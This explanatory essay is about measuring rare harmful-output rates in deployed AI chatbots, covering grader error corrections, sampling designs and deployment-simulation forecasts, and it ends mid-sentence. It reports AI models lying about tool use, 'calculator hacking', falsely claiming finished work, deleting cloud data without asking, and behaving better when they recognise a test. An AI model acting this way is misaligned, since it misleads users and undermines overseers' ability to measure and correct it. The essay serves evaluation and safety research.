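A grader can miss a harmful output or flag a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. On average, the share of all outputs it flags is:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 0.1% of conversations end in a harmful output, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.19%, where the first term is the real failures the grader catches and the second is its false alarms. This is nearly double the true rate, even though the grader judges about 99.9% of conversations correctly.

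The same grader does far worse on the running example, where failures are rarer:

| | Conversations a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 71 | 64 |
| Harmless | 9,999,929 | about 10,000 |

The measured rate is about 1,006 per million, 142 times the true 7.1. Only one flag in 157 is a real failure.

Dividing the identity by the true rate shows why false positives dominate. When failures are rare, the measured rate is too high by a factor of about:

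sensitivity + false positive rate / true rate

A grader that misses half of all failures lowers this factor by 0.5, however rare the failures are. The second term has no such limit, and it grows as failures get rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a model to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. To limit the second term, the Pinterest team tunes the model's instructions to minimize false positives, subject to a minimum sensitivity. The team also treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until it has graded the same items again and experts have looked at the most influential ones.

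### Working backward to the true rate

Anyone who knows both error rates can undo their effect. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

measured rate = false positive rate + true rate × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

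Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which calls the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. In the running example, the correction is (0.00100638 − 0.001) / 0.899, which equals the true rate of 7.1 per million. The grader must be more likely to flag a harmful output than a harmless one, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

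The grader's error rates must also be measured on outputs like those being judged. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of the harmless replies to attacks and harmful requests, where refusals often mention the forbidden subject, but only 0.01% of replies to ordinary requests. Its false positive rate over the whole service is then about 0.012%. An evaluator who measured that rate on a red team's transcripts would put 2% into the formula and estimate a deployed rate of about −2.3%. Dobi and colleagues avoid this error by having people check a random subsample of the same daily sample that the grading model judges.

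An evaluator also cannot use error rates measured for a different grader. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, one grading model, given no worked examples, missed violations at least 14 times as often as it raised false alarms, while another raised false alarms more often than it missed violations. The first model's safety filter also refused to judge many of the violating cases. An evaluator who counted those refusals as "not harmful" would miss outputs the test was meant to find.

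Some apparent grader errors are mistakes in the reference labels. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims and labeled each answer by whether it repeated the claim. It then reviewed 25 answers that a grader had flagged but that were labeled clean. None was a clear false alarm, and in 22 the grader had found a different, real error.

Sensitivity is hard to measure on a random sample because the sample contains so few failures. A red team can supply harmful outputs to test the grader on, but these outputs may be more blatant than the failures in ordinary use, in which case the test would overestimate the grader's sensitivity. If the true sensitivity were 45% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be too low by a factor of two. A wrong false positive rate can cause a much larger error.

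### When the correction breaks down

In the running example, the false positive rate is 0.1%. An evaluator who believed it was 0.099% would get a corrected rate of 18 per million, and one who believed it was 0.101% would get −4 per million. The correction subtracts one number from another that is almost equal to it, so a 1% relative error in the false positive rate changes the result by more than the rate of harmful outputs being estimated.

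Measuring the false positive rate precisely enough is expensive. For its typical error to be as small as the true rate of 7.1 per million, people would have to check about 20 million harmless conversations, two days' traffic. The general formula for the variance of the corrected rate shows where the trouble lies:

[variance of measured rate + (true rate)² × variance of sensitivity + (1 − true rate)² × variance of false positive rate] / (sensitivity − false positive rate)²

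When a failure is rare, the sensitivity term is negligible because it is multiplied by the square of the true rate, while the false positive term keeps nearly its full weight. Grading more conversations shrinks only the first term.

An April 2020 survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had this problem. Of its 3,330 volunteers, 50 (1.5%) tested positive. The test had caught 130 of 157 known positive samples and wrongly flagged 3 of 371 known negative ones. With those figures, the correction lowers the estimate from 1.5% to about 0.85%. But 3 errors in 371 are compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2.3%, which would produce about 78 positives among 3,330 people without antibodies. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the survey in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, and all but one of the 95% intervals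 they calculated from these data included zero.

The survey's organizers had also weighted their results to match the county's population before correcting for test errors. The weighting raised the count of positives from 50 to 94. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) warns that weighting first could understate the uncertainty. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend a model that estimates the prevalence and the error rates together and lets the error rates vary between experiments.

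### Confidence intervals for model graders

Several groups have recently adapted these methods to language models that grade other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the graded outputs and the smaller human-labeled set used to measure the grader. Their method starts with a pilot of about ten harmful and ten harmless examples, then divides the remaining human labels between the two kinds to make the interval as short as possible. In the running example, the best division would be nearly 15,000 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

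Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. They convert the limit into the rate that the grader would report at that limit, then lower that rate to allow for uncertainty about the grader. Their main illustration uses 100 human labels, 10,000 model labels and a limit of 25%. Even there, having to estimate the grader's error rates made every practical method noticeably weaker than a test given the exact rates. If the developer in the running example wanted to show a failure rate below 10 per million, the test would have to distinguish a reported rate of 0.1000%, for a model that never fails, from 0.1009%, for a model exactly at the limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds bounds on how bad the grader could be, which helps only as far as someone can justify bounds tight enough to separate those rates.

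Some methods, such as prediction-powered inference, don't require estimating the grader's error rates. Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's measured rate and subtracts the average difference between the grader's labels and people's labels on a small random sample. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with Rogan-Gladen on people's preferences between pairs of chatbots. The best versions gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, against 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. But the true rates were all near 50%, and the simulations went no lower than 10%. For the running example, their variance formula implies that even the best version would need only about 0.6% fewer human labels than ignoring the grader entirely.

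Model graders often save little human labeling even when the event is common. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared how many human labels were needed to measure each grader's error rates with how many were needed to estimate accuracy directly from a random sample, at equal precision. Using the grader saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on one benchmark and in none on another. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as using no grader.

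By the same formula, using the grader in the running example would require about 174 times as many labels as direct review. It would require fewer labels than direct review only if its false positive rate were below about 6 per million.

### A grader that reported zero

A grader with very low sensitivity can instead make the estimated failure rate too low. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a commercial AI agent that takes food and drink orders, along with the automated gate meant to catch its mistakes. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate passed every one, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. Across all batches, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the system caught roughly 18% of recurring problems.

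No correction can turn that measured rate of zero into a useful estimate. The numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is then zero or negative, whatever the sensitivity. Calculating an upper bound on the true rate requires a known minimum sensitivity. By the rule of three, no flags in 100 conversations puts the measured rate below 3%, and dividing that limit by the sensitivity gives an upper bound on the true rate. If the gate were known to catch at least 20% of defects, the bound would be 15%. But it had caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity could have been zero, in which case there is no bound.

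The grading model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate never used these notes. It responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. A program that favored difficult situations generated the conversations, so the gate might catch a larger share of bugs in live traffic. Developers still have to measure sensitivity on the whole system that produces the reported number. They can do this by planting known harmful outputs among the real ones and counting how many reach the final report.

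### Checking the flagged and the unflagged

The practical remedy is to use the grader to decide where people should look, and to let people's judgments supply the estimate:

1. The grader screens every conversation, or a large random sample of them.
2. People check all the flagged conversations, or a random sample of them.
3. People check a random sample of the unflagged conversations, to estimate what the grader missed.
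4. The evaluator multiplies the harmful share found in each group by that group's share of all conversations, and adds the two results.

Choi and colleagues use the same arithmetic with groups based on a model's self-reported confidence. Their estimate is unbiased even if the confidence scores are poor, because they sample randomly within each group. Likewise, the estimate here doesn't require knowing the grader's error rates, and a bad grader only makes it less precise.

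In the running example, people would check about 10,064 flags a day and find the 64 real failures. At a minute each, that takes 168 hours. Checking a random sample of 2,000 flags instead would take 33 hours and estimate the number of real failures with a margin of error of about ±31.

Researchers sometimes skip the third step. *Fetal Alcohol Spectrum Disorder Prevalence Studies in School Settings*, a review of studies that screen schoolchildren in stages, found that some researchers never examined the children who passed the first screen. They tended to assume that none of these children had the disorder, which makes the estimate too low if the screen missed anyone. In better studies, researchers examined a random subsample of these children.

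That sample has to be large. Here is what the evaluator could conclude, with 95% confidence, after checking every flag and finding no failures among the unflagged conversations:

| Unflagged conversations checked | Upper bound on missed failures a day | Upper bound on deployed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 per million |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 306 per million |
| 100,000 | 300 | 36 per million |
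| 470,000 | 64 | 13 per million |

A reasonable target is a sample large enough that the bound on missed failures is no higher than the number already found. The sample size needed is about 3 divided by the rate of confirmed failures, or 3 / 0.0000064 ≈ 470,000. The grader actually misses seven failures a day, so such a sample has a 28% chance of including at least one. Finding exactly one would raise the last bound to about 16 per million.

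So people still have to read a large sample even with the grader. At 470,000 conversations, it is slightly larger than the 422,000 random conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing any failure, but the grader makes the estimate more precise. Checking every flag counts 90% of the failures directly and leaves only the missed 10% to estimate, so the result is about as precise as reading nearly ten times as many conversations at random. The evaluator could also have a stronger model read the unflagged sample and ask people to confirm only what it flags. If that model is known to catch at least 80% of the remaining failures, the bound on missed failures rises by a quarter.

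Human reviewers make mistakes too, and their false positives distort the estimate most when they occur in the unflagged sample. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 10,000 as harmful, they would add about 1,000 nonexistent failures a day to the estimate. On one of Pinterest's expert-labeled test sets, taking the majority vote of three reviewers cut the false positive rate by 1.9 percentage points, so single reviewers must have wrongly marked at least 1.9% of harmless items as harmful. Most chatbot conversations are probably easier to judge, but several people should still confirm every failure found among the unflagged conversations.

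A second reader is also needed to catch failures that the first one misses. When Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one reported defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader had missed a real defect.

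## Drawing a random sample from real traffic

Until people start using a new model, there are no real conversations with it to sample. The developer does have logs of conversations with the model it is about to replace. In a deployment simulation, the developer takes a random sample of those conversations and has the new model write the next reply in each. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe five steps:

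1. Draw user turns at random, with equal chances, from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that turn, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind and apply it to the replies. The share flagged is the forecast of the deployed rate.
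5. After release, apply the same procedure to a sample of the new model's real replies, and report how far off the forecast was.

For example, if the sample includes a student's third question about an essay, the new model is given the old model's first two answers and writes its own third. Random selection keeps the sample representative of past traffic. The forecast is also reliable only if people use the new model much as they used the old one and the simulation works like the real product.

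### How OpenAI tested its forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, from harassment and hate to inventing the results of a web search. GPT-5 did all the grading.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its work, recording its predictions and statistical tests before looking at the outcomes. It predicted that its forecasts would beat two alternatives and that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about one reply in 35,000.

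The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

### Selected prompts against random ones

One alternative was Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that OpenAI chose because they had made earlier models misbehave. This comparison of selected and random samples is unusually direct because both come from real use and differ mainly in how OpenAI chose them.

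The simplest thing to forecast is whether a kind of misbehavior will become more or less common. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. Williams and colleagues list the results:

| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
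| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

For the larger changes, the selected prompts predicted whether harmful replies would rise or fall little better than chance. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, replies that helped with violent crime fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000, while the failure rate on the matching Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

Three of the six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the set gave no direction. Without extremism, the gap is much smaller, at nine out of ten against seven out of ten. Extremist replies were also so rare in real traffic, at most 5 per 100,000, that chance may have decided some of the directions seen there. Still, a test set that produces no failures in a category where users do encounter them is a poor guide to that category.

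The selected prompts did worse as a guide to how common each failure was. For GPT-5.4:

| Category | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Real rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 0.011% | 0 |

No single factor converts the first column of rates into the second. Williams and colleagues therefore made a separate conversion for each category by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the two rates for the three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the conversion gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation's forecast was 12.0. For harassment, self-harm and violence, the converted estimate was closer to the real rate than the simulation's forecast was. But fitting such a conversion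 requires the real rates for earlier models, which can only come from sampling real traffic.

To compare the methods, the team scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the real counts, then averaged the difference in scores over the nine categories. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favor either one. Of the 512 ways to assign plus or minus signs to the nine differences, 24 gave an average at least as favorable to the simulation as the observed average, which gives a p-value of 0.047.

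### The forecast that nothing would change

The other rival was the assumption that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. The simulation did not beat it. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A few categories show how mixed the results were, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
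|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast that this behavior would almost disappear, but it tripled, making it 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now. The simulation would still have given warning of the threefold rise in lying about tools, which assuming no change could not do.

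The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. OpenAI argues that the large changes matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will change that much. Choosing them afterward guarantees that the no-change forecast was off by at least a factor of 1.5 in every one.

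The p-values also moved as the team revised its work:

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrections fixed a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates and a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate, and both made the rivals stronger. The team found the first mistake after seeing the outcomes, so it does not count the final 0.047 as confirming its hypothesis. There is decent but not overwhelming evidence that random prompts beat selected ones, and no good evidence yet that simulating a release beats assuming nothing will change.

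OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across all three releases. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would therefore be about 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Across the 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. Much of this correlation must come from some behaviors being consistently common and others consistently rare, which the no-change forecast would also capture.

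### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations changed or because the simulation was unrealistic. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on samples of its own real conversations. The ratio of forecast to outcome is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate)

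The first ratio on the right compares simulations that differ only in whose conversations they use, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures flaws in the simulation. These two errors can cancel. If the old conversations made a behavior look half as common and the simulation made it look twice as common, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

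Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main flaw was that it generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, and it has since fixed this.

A developer can look for such flaws before a release by simulating the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with what that model actually did. OpenAI did this for its GPT-5.6 safety report, with GPT-5.5 as the old model. The median error was again 1.5-fold, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI then compared a simulated GPT-5.6 with a simulated GPT-5.5, so that flaws affecting both would partly cancel. One forecast was that false claims of having finished the work would fall by about 30%.

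Improving the simulation after publishing a forecast makes that forecast harder to check. OpenAI changed its methods so much after publishing the GPT-5.5 forecasts that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates.

### What the check after release cannot catch

The check uses the same grader as the forecast, so the grader's mistakes affect both. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000, and the true rate of some behavior rises from 1 to 4 per 100,000. A perfect simulation would forecast 14 and the check would find 14, so the forecast would look excellent even though 10 of the 14 flags were false. Williams and colleagues had validated their graders in earlier work, but many of the rates are below 20 per 100,000, where even a very low false positive rate matters. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than it would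 like.

The check also leaves out the same users and products as the forecast, such as temporary chats, so neither number would include misbehavior concentrated there.

Misbehavior rates also drift from week to week, often by more than they change from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. This drift makes a forecast less certain than its confidence interval suggests. If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated replies, the estimate is 10 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 15. That interval accounts for sampling error, but not for changes in what people ask next month because of a new school term or a new feature. Sampling over several months averages out seasonal differences, while sampling only the latest weeks better matches current use. Williams and colleagues chose long periods and later concluded that recent conversations might have been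 better. Their check of GPT-5.4 covered only the second and third weeks after its release, too early to catch any failures that appear as users get to know the model or attackers adapt to it.

The simulation also stops after one reply. If a new model tends to encourage a user's delusions a little more at each turn, the simulation will miss most of the effect, because the old model wrote all the earlier turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. This is somewhat reassuring for the common behaviors the team tracked, but the result may not hold for failures that build up slowly.

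### Events too rare for the sample

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The service in the running example produces 1.4 harmful replies per million, so a simulation of 200,000 replies would contain 0.28 on average and usually none. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

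Finding a new kind of failure takes more cases than measuring a known one. In its prediction about new misbehavior, the team assumed that its automated search would find anything that occurred at least ten times among the 700,000 replies. To allow for up to ten new kinds at once, the team wanted each to have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. This requires an average of 20 occurrences in 700,000 replies, which gives the limit of one in 35,000.

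The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, as predicted. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the search detects everything that occurs ten times. The only evidence that it does is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, and calculator hacking was fairly common in that model.

### Models that use tools

The log of an ordinary chat contains nearly everything the model needs to write its next reply. A coding agent, however, may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each can depend on files and online services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast.

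Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding product. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the team gave the tool-playing model four aids:

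- the record of the original session
- a copy of the code as it had stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The team had tuned the simulation against this judge while also improving it, so another judge might do better. The figure was about 42% in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which used a newer judge.

At least one forecast of this kind was roughly accurate. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-5.6 predicted an increase in serious misbehavior, defined as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of employees' use of the model found increases of similar size.

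OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 tasks. The grader flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. The gap of 39 is nearly four times its standard deviation of about √(34 + 73), or 10, so chance is unlikely to explain it. OpenAI warns that its employees use Codex differently from its customers, so these figures do not estimate the deployed rate for the public.

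### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave better when it recognizes that someone is testing it. According to OpenAI, this has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. The effect on a measured rate can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and in 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 99% of a test set, the measured rate will be:

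0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.11%

If the model mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its deployed rate will be about 0.96%, nearly nine times higher than the rate measured in tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not close this gap.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests. They asked it to classify conversations as real use or tests, searched the reasoning it wrote before its replies for statements that it was in an alignment test, and searched the same reasoning for any thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee it.

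| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The model mostly recognized conventional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

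The first row shows what the model can recognize when asked, but it may not notice the same things unprompted or act on them. The other two rows are more relevant to a rate, but they include only what the model wrote down. All three still give good reason to trust a rate from replayed conversations more than one from artificial tests.

The match was less close for GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. That could have made Astra look safer than it is. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness stated in the reasoning does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could. The original sessions came from several models, so the 0.76%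 is an imperfect comparison, and OpenAI puts more weight on how often its judge mistook simulated sessions for real ones.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Because outside researchers usually can't sample a company's logs, Williams and colleagues repeated their study with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. The team drew 100,000 conversations at random for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and had the model write a new final reply to each.

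The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent logs, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.00014). An outsider using WildChat to predict which of two models would do better would have been right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the estimate is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could easily be 1 or 100. That accuracy is enough to separate common failures from very rare ones. The estimates also picked up calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the conversations predate the behavior.

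WildChat did worst on six categories linked to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in other categories. That doesn't fit easily with their average error of 3.6-fold for all the misalignment categories, which include these six, so they must have measured error differently. WildChat did poorly on the six because most of the sampled conversations were short. About two-thirds had no more than two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

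Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to judge from the reply alone.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies that can't share their logs. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. The ranking hardly changed with a different grader, but that grader was also an OpenAI model, like GPT-5.4, and could have shared a bias toward OpenAI's models.

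This agreement supports the order of the models, but not the rates. Petri tests for serious failures such as deception and undermining oversight, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect common faults, such as going along with requests too readily. Real deployed rates were available only for OpenAI's models, so the study doesn't show whether WildChat predicts the rates of other companies' models equally well.

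## Oversampling risky prompts and weighting the results back

When failures are too rare to show up in a simple random sample, an evaluator can draw more conversations from the kinds of use where failures are likely, as Williams and colleagues suggest. This greatly overrepresents failures in the sample, but weighting corrects for that if the evaluator knows the inclusion probability of every conversation.

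### How the weights work

As before, let D(x) be the share of deployed use that is prompt x, T(x) its share of the tests, and p(x) its elicitation probability. The deployed rate is the sum of D(x) × p(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by T(x) doesn't change it:

deployed rate = sum of T(x) × [D(x) / T(x)] × p(x)

The right-hand side averages over the tests, counting a failure on prompt x as D(x)/T(x) failures. So an average under one distribution equals a weighted average under another. Prompts get weights below 1 if they are more common in the tests than in use, and above 1 if they are less common.

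Suppose an evaluator of the running example tests 1,000 conversations from each of the three groups. The average results are:

| Group | Share of use | Share of tests | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 99.89% | 33.3% | 3.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Plain harmful requests | 0.1% | 33.3% | 0.003 | 2 | 0.006 |
| Deliberate attacks | 0.01% | 33.3% | 0.0003 | 50 | 0.015 |
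| All | 100% | 100% | – | 52 | 0.0213 |

Without weights, the failure rate is 52 in 3,000, or 1.7%. With weights, it is 0.0213 in 3,000, or 7.1 per million, which is the true rate.

Nobody knows D(x) for a single prompt, since nobody can say how often the public will send one particular paragraph. Sampling from a log gets round this problem. Each logged conversation counts once in the population, and the evaluator chooses its inclusion probability π. Counting each sampled failure as 1/π failures gives the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952:

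estimated failures in the log = sum of 1/π over the failures in the sample

Dividing by the number of conversations in the log gives an unbiased estimate of the rate.

A good sampling design gives high inclusion probabilities to the conversations most likely to fail, which makes the weighted estimate more precise. If conversations enter the sample independently, each failure in the log adds 1/π − 1 to the variance of the estimate, where π is that conversation's inclusion probability. A failure that is certain to be sampled adds nothing, while one with a 1 in 1,000 chance adds 999.

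When the selection probabilities are very unequal, some evaluators divide by the sum of the sample's weights instead of the known population size. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of models that work with code, uses this method, called the Hájek estimator, because it is numerically more stable. The same weighting works for a model's answers, so an evaluator can sample answers from a less safe model and reweight them to estimate the deployed model's rate of harmful outputs.

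### Nothing may have a zero chance

If T(x) is zero for some prompt, the weight D(x)/T(x) is undefined. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, which is that every input that occurs in the population and can fail must have a nonzero chance of being selected. Since nobody knows beforehand which inputs can't fail, it is safest to give every input in the population a nonzero chance.

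One way to limit the weights is to draw a fixed share of the tests, such as 10%, in proportion to real use. T(x) is then at least a tenth of D(x), so no weight D(x)/T(x) can exceed 10.

Kim and colleagues used this safeguard when they estimated how often three small models fail at school math problems. They wrote templates with interchangeable names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each problem. Failures clustered heavily. On one problem about colored balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their program first drew versions at random, then used the names and numbers that appeared in failures more often in the next round. After up to ten rounds, it mixed the original distribution back in and weighted the results.

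In the best case, Kim and colleagues' method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. Many of the other reductions were less than fivefold, and in a few cases there was none. The 156-fold reduction also depended on counting a failure only when the majority vote among 16 answers was wrong. With a vote among four answers, the reduction on the same problem almost disappeared. Chatbot users get a single answer, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well in that setting because failures are more scattered.

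They could calculate the weights exactly because they had invented the population and made every version equally likely. An evaluator who samples from old logs knows the probabilities for those logs but not for uses that haven't appeared yet. Williams and colleagues warn that even a weighted sample of old conversations will miss risks created by a new model's abilities if old prompts don't bring them out.

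### The running example by strata

In a stratified sample, the evaluator divides the population into strata, draws at random within each, and averages the strata's failure rates, weighting each by its stratum's share of use. A classifier could sort the users' prompts into strata. Its mistakes don't bias the estimate as long as the evaluator bases the weights on how the classifier sorted the prompts. But any attack it misses ends up among the ordinary requests, and the evaluator tests only a small fraction of those.

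For simplicity, suppose the classifier sorts the running example perfectly, and the evaluator draws 1,000 attacks and 5,000 plain harmful requests from the past month's logs. On average, 50 of the attacks and 10 of the harmful requests fail. Together the two strata contribute:

0.0001 × 50/1,000 + 0.001 × 10/5,000 = 0.000007

The weighted estimate is 7 harmful outputs per million conversations, with a margin of error of about ±1.8 per million. A simple random sample would need about 8 million conversations to be that precise, compared with the 6,000 tests used here.

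The margin doesn't cover the ordinary requests, which make up 99.89% of use. Suppose the evaluator also tests 10,000 of those and finds no failures. By the rule of three, their failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 3,000 failures a day, which is more than 40 times the true total for the whole service. After 16,000 tests, the best estimate is 7 per million, but the upper bound is a little over 300 per million.

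The evaluator would need to test about 3 million ordinary requests without seeing a failure to bring the bound for those requests down to 10 failures a day. Even at the true rate of one in 10 million, a sample that size has a 26% chance of containing at least one failure. A single failure would raise the bound to about 16 a day.

Oversampling saves tests where the evaluator already expects failures. It can't make it cheap to show that failures are rare everywhere else.

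### Dividing the tests among strata

Neyman's 1934 paper also gives a rule for dividing a fixed number of tests so that the typical error is as small as possible. The number of tests in each stratum should be proportional to:

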